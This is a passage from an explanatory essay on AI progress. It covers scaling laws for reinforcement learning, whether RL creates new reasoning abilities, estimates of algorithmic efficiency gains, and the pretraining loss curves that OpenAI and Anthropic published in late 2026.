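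These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of RL because they capture everything that changed after pretraining, including other training data and the longer answers that reasoning models write. The index also consists mainly of benchmarks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work.

In late November, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly models improve when base-model loss stays constant. The study covered 19 reasoning models with openly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted it for differences in how the models split text into tokens. A linear formula then predicted each reasoning model's index score from its base model's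 loss and its own release date:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × date

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as theirs (interval: 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

This estimate implies that scores would still have risen about half as fast if the base models' loss had stopped falling. The choice of test text made little difference. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's loss chart favors recent models because it measures loss on code, and developers now train models on more code.

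However, the sample has only 19 models, and the effects of loss and release date are hard to separate if newer base models also have lower losses. Release date also reflects every other improvement over time, including practice on benchmark tasks and training on the output of stronger models. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to leading closed models. The sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the initial jump in accuracy that came from teaching models to reason. From GPT-4o to o3, almost all of the gain came without a fall in loss.

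That jump may have happened at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a late-2026 comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from large-scale RL arriving later, rather than from AI systems speeding up AI research, as others had suggested. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because Anthropic changed much else in the same period.

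### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues tested whether gains from RL follow a predictable curve, using more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors (GPU-hours). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems, had the model attempt each of these 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted the share of correct attempts with an S-shaped curve:

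R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest experiment B was 1.7, which gives these values:

| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain achieved |
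|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes within about two tenfold increases in compute, and further increases add almost nothing. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, however large the model already is.

Khatri and colleagues tested the S-curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, excluding the unstable first 1,500, and predicting the next 50,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same hours predicted a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but did not change the S-curve's. The S-curve also predicted the performance of a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, up to 45,000 GPU-hours using data from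 the first 16,000.

These forecasts span only twofold and threefold increases in compute, while Bhagia and colleagues' pretraining forecasts spanned increases of about 80 and 200 times. Khatri and colleagues also tested on problems of the same kind as those in training, so the curve predicts scores on other tests less directly. The curve describes only stable training methods. Khatri and colleagues' original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many solutions ran past the length limit.

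*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those in coding and planning varied more. The levelling-off usually appears only late in training, at a scale that most researchers cannot afford, so a short run may look like steady progress even if it is approaching a ceiling.

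The accuracy ceiling depends on more than RL compute. In one early comparison, storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings than methods that improved more slowly, so a developer choosing after a short trial could pick the wrong one.

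Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, undoing any single one hardly changed the ceiling. With a sound method, the main limits may therefore be the base model, the problems and the permitted length of reasoning. Their runs went through the same problems many times, so the ceiling is for one model trained on one set of problems. New problems or a better base model would start a new S-curve, and a company could keep improving its models by moving from one curve to the next. A long-range forecast would need a formula for how the ceiling rises with pretraining compute, but nobody has published one.

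### The cost of longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that these gains will become too expensive to sustain. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he writes that reinforcement learning (RL) helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. RL also improves models when the length of their answers is fixed, but Ord considers that improvement too small to drive much progress.

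Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate the returns to RL compute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore gave about the same gain as a threefold increase in inference compute. If ten times the inference compute added 10 points to a score, ten times the RL compute would add only 5.

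In the academic version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord explains that companies could make such increases because they had started with very little RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by only a third, but the next tenfold increase would have more than tripled it. Khatri and colleagues also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

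Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning once RL becomes the largest part of the training budget. A company pays for training once, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If a task needs 100 times as many tokens, each use costs about 100 times as much at the same price per token.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls this framing useful but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an ability that is expensive at first may soon be cheap. It also describes the data on RL scaling as too thin for firm conclusions. Both objections are reasonable, but users who want the newest abilities before prices fall must still pay more for them.

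Khatri and colleagues' experiments also show that the exchange rate between RL and inference compute cannot stay constant throughout training. On their S-curve, a tenfold increase in RL compute produces most of the total gain around the midpoint but almost none near the ceiling. They also limited the length of the reasoning, so a substantial gain can come from using a fixed limit better. But the average length could still have grown within the limit, and the longer limit did eventually lead to better results, as we would expect from Ord's argument.

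Ord's broader forecast of slower progress also assumed that growth in pretraining compute had stalled. This may have been partly right, since most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But pretraining still improved. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Scores have not shown the expected slowdown either. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's score on Anthropic's index rose from 149 to 176.4, or about 17 points a year. Ord's exchange rate could still be correct for a fixed method, with better base models and methods accounting for the rest of the progress.

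### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more likely to solve problems that it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but with hundreds of attempts it estimates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

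An invented example with two problems shows why the two measures can disagree.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more accurate on a single attempt, but it has lost the approach that occasionally solved problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL on mathematics problems. The RL versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. On a competition test, one RL model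 started almost 30% ahead but eventually fell behind. Experiments with code and questions about images gave similar results.

Lucky guesses could have made the base models seem able to solve more problems than they can. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. On the competition test, the figures were five of six and four of six, but six problems are too few to show a difference between the models. Guessing is less likely to explain the coding results, because a program will almost never pass all its tests by luck.

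The base models also gave reasonable probabilities to the RL models' solutions, which suggests that RL had mostly selected reasoning the base models could already produce. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods had not produced fundamentally new reasoning, but thought that longer training, or letting models interact with an environment over many steps, might do so.

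Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The project used periodic resets and other measures to keep the model's answers varied and its training stable. On some benchmarks, the model performed about as well as larger ones. This is evidence that RL does not have to cause the narrowing Yue and colleagues saw, although a small model has more left to learn than a large one.

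*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem of a first success. Its method finds problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability through repeated attempts, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses RL to make the new approach reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result shows that training that includes RL can extend a model's abilities, but not that RL alone can do so, because the new reasoning may have come from the teacher.

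The distinction between gaining new abilities and making existing ones more reliable also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model succeeds at each step half the time. It would finish the task about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 would almost certainly be zero. If RL raised the success rate on each step to 99%, the model would finish the task 82% of the time. In practice it would have gained a new ability, although it could already perform every step.

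Before paying for RL, a developer can check how often the base model succeeds to find tasks that RL is likely to improve. Tasks the model solves once in a few hundred attempts are good candidates for rapid improvement, and so are long tasks whose individual steps it can sometimes complete. If it never completes even the individual steps, more RL compute is unlikely to help unless the developer also adds easier problems, partial credit or examples of success.

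## How fast the computation needed for a given result has fallen

By most estimates, the training compute needed for a fixed result falls severalfold each year as data and methods improve, but the estimates have very wide ranges. More recent experiments suggest that much of the measured gain came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

More compute moves a developer along a scaling curve, while better methods or data shift the curve. Researchers combine the two in effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. If compute grows fourfold in a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 12-fold. The new model then does as well as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the original compute.

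Training compute and methods have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose the best score rises 10 points a year while training compute quadruples each year. The extra compute might account for all 10 points, or for only 5, with better methods adding the other 5. Both explanations fit every model on the trend equally well. Telling them apart requires models off the trend, such as a small model from a late year.

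The model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. But small recent models often learn from the output of larger ones, and the usual estimates leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute.

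### Estimates from published models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on one of three standard texts. They then added time to the 2022 scaling law:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

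Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set how fast better methods shrink the two terms. The formula omits the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it. In this formula, better methods act like extra parameters and extra training data. Compute is proportional to parameters times training data, so their growth rates add. If better methods had the same effect as doubling both every 16 months, the compute needed for a given result would halve every eight months.

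Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months. The median across versions was 7.5 months, which they round to eight, or a 2.8-fold gain each year. The uncertainty interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold gain each year. Epoch AI's original summary of the work gave a narrower range, 5 to 14 months.

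Compounding the median rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. The researchers attributed 60–95% of the fall in loss to more compute and data, and 5–40% to better methods.

This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

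Later researchers used benchmark scores instead of loss. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) solves this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common, through other models with scores on the tests used for each. The paper's main method gives a sixfold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, with results from twofold to 50-fold across model families. A simpler statistical fit gives 20-fold.

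The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It considers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less compute than any before them, and finds that the compute needed for a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from later training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so the next company to match them could easily use far less.

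That objection is valid because the studies measure different things. The compute needed to catch up with an existing model can fall very quickly without the best methods improving at the same rate. Extrapolating from short comparisons also gives absurd rates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept rising fivefold every month, it would rise 244-million-fold in a year.

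*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) related compute to METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. The table gives its estimate and the others as Ho lists them.

| Source | Measure of ability | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
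| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| MIRI, overall judgment | Benchmark index | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Ho's own best guess is that the computation needed for a given result falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess covers training after pretraining, for which there is little public data. The data behind the estimates in the table end before 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, according to Cotra and Denain.

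### Why the price of an answer fell faster

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives another widely quoted figure, a 13-fold fall each year in the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. This figure does not measure the fall in the compute needed to train such a model. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds an average fall of about 47% a quarter.

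The price of an answer depends on methods, chip costs, answer length, model size and the seller's profit margin. It can fall even while training compute rises. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model an eighth the size of Chinchilla would match its loss if trained on about 14 times as much text. Training it would take 1.8 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, but generating each token of an answer would take only an eighth as much. A forecaster who treated the 13-fold figure as a gain in training efficiency would therefore be mixing several kinds of progress.

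### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions were responsible for the rapid improvement in efficiency. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, and the method for encoding each token's position in the text.

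Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements tested, including the change of network design described below, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for untested inventions brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

They found a likely explanation when they varied the scale. Before 2017, leading language models often used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, the design behind GPT and Claude, uses attention to draw directly on earlier tokens. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4.

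The gain grows because the two scaling curves have different slopes. If reducible loss falls as C^−p with the old design and as C^−q with the new one, matching a new model that used compute C takes old-design compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale when q equals p, but when q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute even if nobody invents anything else.

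Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They also estimated the gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' split. This gain also grows with scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| From the 2020 split to the 2022 split | 3.7× |
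| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total averages about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, not far below Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. At 10¹⁶ operations, however, progress over the whole period could have been as little as 20-fold.

With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency gain of a modern Transformer over an LSTM rises about 63% a year with no new inventions. By the same relation, it would rise about 27% a year if compute only doubled each year, and not at all if compute stopped growing. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models shows no yearly progress at any rate of compute growth. Today's Transformer curve already includes the steeper slope, so a forecaster who extends it and also adds a yearly efficiency gain measured against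 older designs would count part of the improvement twice.

Compute may also limit progress because researchers need it for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, spending on compute contributes to better methods, so when growth in compute slows, methods also improve more slowly. Some ideas look useful only at large scale, so a company that never trains a large model may never discover their value.

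### Objections and evidence from small models

Gundlach and colleagues' case is weakest in how far it extrapolates. Their LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/100,000 of the scale at which they estimate the 352-fold gain. When they varied the difference in slope by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the slope itself might change at larger scales. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs well than into scaling transformers, so better settings could narrow the gap.

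Ho accepts that dependence on scale explains part of the measured progress, but points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more natural explanation for that improvement, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test data. Ho and colleagues' earlier dataset does not settle the question either, because versions of their formula with slopes that changed over time fitted almost as well as versions in which better methods shifted the whole curve.

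The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows progress in detail at a small, fixed scale. Contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors, starting from a design with 124 million parameters. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year.

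Much of this gain came from catching up with existing techniques. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques that contestants imported from existing papers or software, 3.0-fold to adaptations and 1.6-fold to ideas invented during the contest. Two analyses that METR cites start from the original GPT-2 of 2019 instead, and find that the operations needed fell only about 1.6- or 1.7-fold a year. Developers later used one of the contest's inventions, an optimizer called Muon, in much larger models such as Kimi K2, but others may work only at the contest's scale.

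Gundlach and colleagues' account predicts the slow rate seen since 2019 for small models. The rate could also be low because the contest fixes the training data, but Patel and Han's experiment, which included better data, also found slow progress. Their combined gain at 10¹⁹ operations was 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Progress at small scale therefore seems to have been real but slower than most estimates for leading models. The difference could be due to dependence on scale, errors in the estimates, or gains from training after pretraining.

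### Leading models with modest training runs

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, a leading model in 2026 would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than ten times Kaplan's figure.

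Willison (2025) reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger.

The disclosure is good evidence that a company can make large advances without following the compute trend, but it does not show how large the efficiency gain was, because Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning, so the company has not just moved the compute to a later stage. But a reply in the same thread notes that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

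Kaplan also thinks that, as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run. This would be surprising if efficiency gains came mainly from larger runs. Yet Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Part of that pays for serving customers, but Anthropic clearly did not make its progress with little compute overall.

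The share of total progress that comes from better methods depends on the estimate of how fast efficiency is improving. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 2.8-fold yearly efficiency gain would account for 43% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold gain would account for 62%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress comes from algorithms.

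### Extrapolating from compute alone

A chart of frontier models' scores against their training compute reflects both growth in compute and gains in efficiency. If each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) adds 10 points to a score, and compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, scores rise 10.8 points a year. A forecaster who ignores efficiency will conclude that ten times the compute adds about 18 points, when it adds only 10 with fixed methods.

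The error stays hidden while both trends continue. If compute growth changes, the result depends on where the efficiency gains come from.

| Yearly growth in compute | Forecast from compute alone | Gains that continue regardless of compute | Gains that depend entirely on compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10.8 points | 10.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 2× | 5.4 points | 7.8 points | 5.4 points |
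| None | 0 points | 4.8 points | 0 points |

Extrapolating from compute alone therefore works after compute growth slows only if efficiency gains slow in proportion. If those gains continue regardless, the forecast will be too low. It will be too high if compute keeps growing fourfold a year but methods stop improving, because scores would then rise 6 points a year instead of the forecast 10.8.

Anthropic's 2026 models are evidence against the last column if "compute" means the size of a single training run, but much weaker evidence if it means all the computation a company uses for research, which has kept growing. In the second case, a shortage of chips could slow progress even at a company whose individual training runs are well below the largest it could run.

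## What the record of frontier models shows

Companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their leading models. OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in response on December 4. These losses have often moved at different times from the models' benchmark scores. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in 2024 and 2025, while its models' scores rose quickly. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, but scores did not accelerate to match.

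### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Pachocki reported the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. The table combines the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, given earlier, with figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability that a model gave to the token that came next.

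| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The 0.76 figure is the loss of one company's model when the new results began. It is weaker evidence of a threshold than Du and colleagues' experiment, in which models of several sizes, trained on the same text, began to improve at the same loss. OpenAI's model had also been trained with reinforcement learning and could reason at length before answering. Pachocki points out that such reasoning does not lower the loss, although it clearly helps with mathematics. An equally good base model with less later training might not have produced the same results.

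The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test because it doesn't specify an ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The blog post that quotes him, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), is otherwise positive about the data. Researchers have had some success with narrower predictions. Snell and colleagues forecast the losses at which models would begin to beat chance on four benchmarks, but they already had the benchmarks and could fine-tune weaker models on them. Nobody had a comparable test for original mathematical research.

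### A steep fall after a flat stretch

Cotra and Denain plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. They left out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits put the speedup at about four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

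A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate but takes about 11 months at the later one. At the later rate, a further fall to Pachocki's range would take another five or six months, but this forecast is weak because it extends a line fitted to less than a year of data.

The ratio of seven also depends on the pre-2026 rate of 0.022 a year, which averages one fast year and a long plateau. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022 and March 2023, but by only about 0.01 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

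The fall in 2026 is only about twice as fast as in the year before GPT-4, but roughly thirty times as fast as during the plateau. If the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 had been spread evenly between GPT-4's release and November 2026, it would have been about 0.04 a year, half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. We would expect a slowdown of that kind from scaling laws, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last. Any explanation of the break therefore has to account for the plateau as well as the steep fall.

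### Two years of research in one model

The simplest explanation for the bend in the chart is that OpenAI's pretraining fell behind and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend. The post also describes it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before.

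A delay can create a sharp break in the trend even if research advances at a constant rate. Suppose a company's methods and chips improve enough to lower loss by 0.04 a year, but technical problems keep it from training a better base model for three years. Its loss stays flat during that time. If it solves the problems in the fourth year and releases a model with all the improvements, loss falls by 0.16 that year because the model includes four years of progress.

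The later models fit this account too. gw puts GPT-6.2 five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then use chips it already had for one or more larger runs. gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the null hypothesis, which any other explanation has to improve on, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

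If the explanation is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and companies without such a delay should have smoother curves. Anthropic's data allow a partial check of the second prediction.

### Anthropic's smoother curve

In an update to its analysis, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggests part of this difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

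The two companies' losses fell by similar proportions, though the losses themselves are not directly comparable. Anthropic's loss fell 15%, from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 0.238 for the unreleased model from August 2026. OpenAI's fell 16%, from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 0.76. The match could be a coincidence, because the percentages depend on how predictable each text is. But we would expect it if both companies made comparable progress and OpenAI's progress reached its models later.

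Anthropic's loss also fell unevenly. It was 0.279 for all three versions of Sonnet from 3.5 to 3.7, so its curve also has a flat part, though a much shorter one. The milder acceleration that METR sees at Anthropic is harder to explain by a delay at OpenAI, so the acceleration at the two companies could have a shared cause.

### Whether AI sped up the research

One possible shared cause is that AI systems now do much of the research. If so, better models would help produce still better ones, and the acceleration should continue or grow instead of ending when a backlog is used up.

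The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it.

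The assessment includes a chart of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw this chart with different selections of models, and the apparent acceleration changed each time. METR's version implies that progress roughly doubled in speed. After allowing for a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, the later rate is about 1.6 times the earlier one. If the faster rate starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, the figure is about 1.7.

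The smaller Opus models alone have recently gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the trend line through Mythos. The two trends cannot both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up partly by learning from Mythos's output. If so, the improvement in Opus would be real, but its trend would overstate how fast Anthropic's best models are advancing.

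dprkay also quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This leaves better methods, better data, a larger staff and help from AI, among other things. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a major factor, and a third favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, apart from the fact that it did not involve AI.

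The timing counts against AI assistance as the cause of OpenAI's break. dprkay guesses that improved methods take three to six months longer to show up through pretraining than through later training. To cause a break in February 2026, AI would therefore have needed to be speeding up pretraining research by autumn 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. However, OpenAI may have had stronger models internally, and the objection does not apply to the continued fall in loss later in 2026. AI assistance is thus a more plausible explanation for why loss kept falling quickly than for why the fall began. The delay explains the beginning better, though both could have contributed.

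### A change in tokens or in the test

Some or all of the curve's shape could also come from how OpenAI measured the losses. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart might not correct for a change in tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and o200k for GPT-4o.

Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 0.96. Without a correction, such a change would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It would not explain why loss stayed level from GPT-4o to o3 or why it fell in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The fall between GPT-3.5 and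 GPT-4 is unaffected because both models used the same tokenizer.

Ord suggested that the chart's shape might be an artifact of the measurement, and that loss on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now emphasize code more in training. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from such choices, including how much code to put in the training data.

In Ivanov's study of open-weight models, the base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material were strongly correlated, which partly answers the point about code. But none of those models is on OpenAI's chart, and public code may not resemble a company's private code.

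OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Unusual files therefore matter more, but every model was tested on the same files, so the resulting error should be similar for neighboring models. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artifact explains the curve. The size of the 2026 fall supports that view, as does a weaker acceleration at the same time in Anthropic's separate data. The exact ratio of seven is much less certain than the recent rapid fall in loss.

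### When capability scores accelerated

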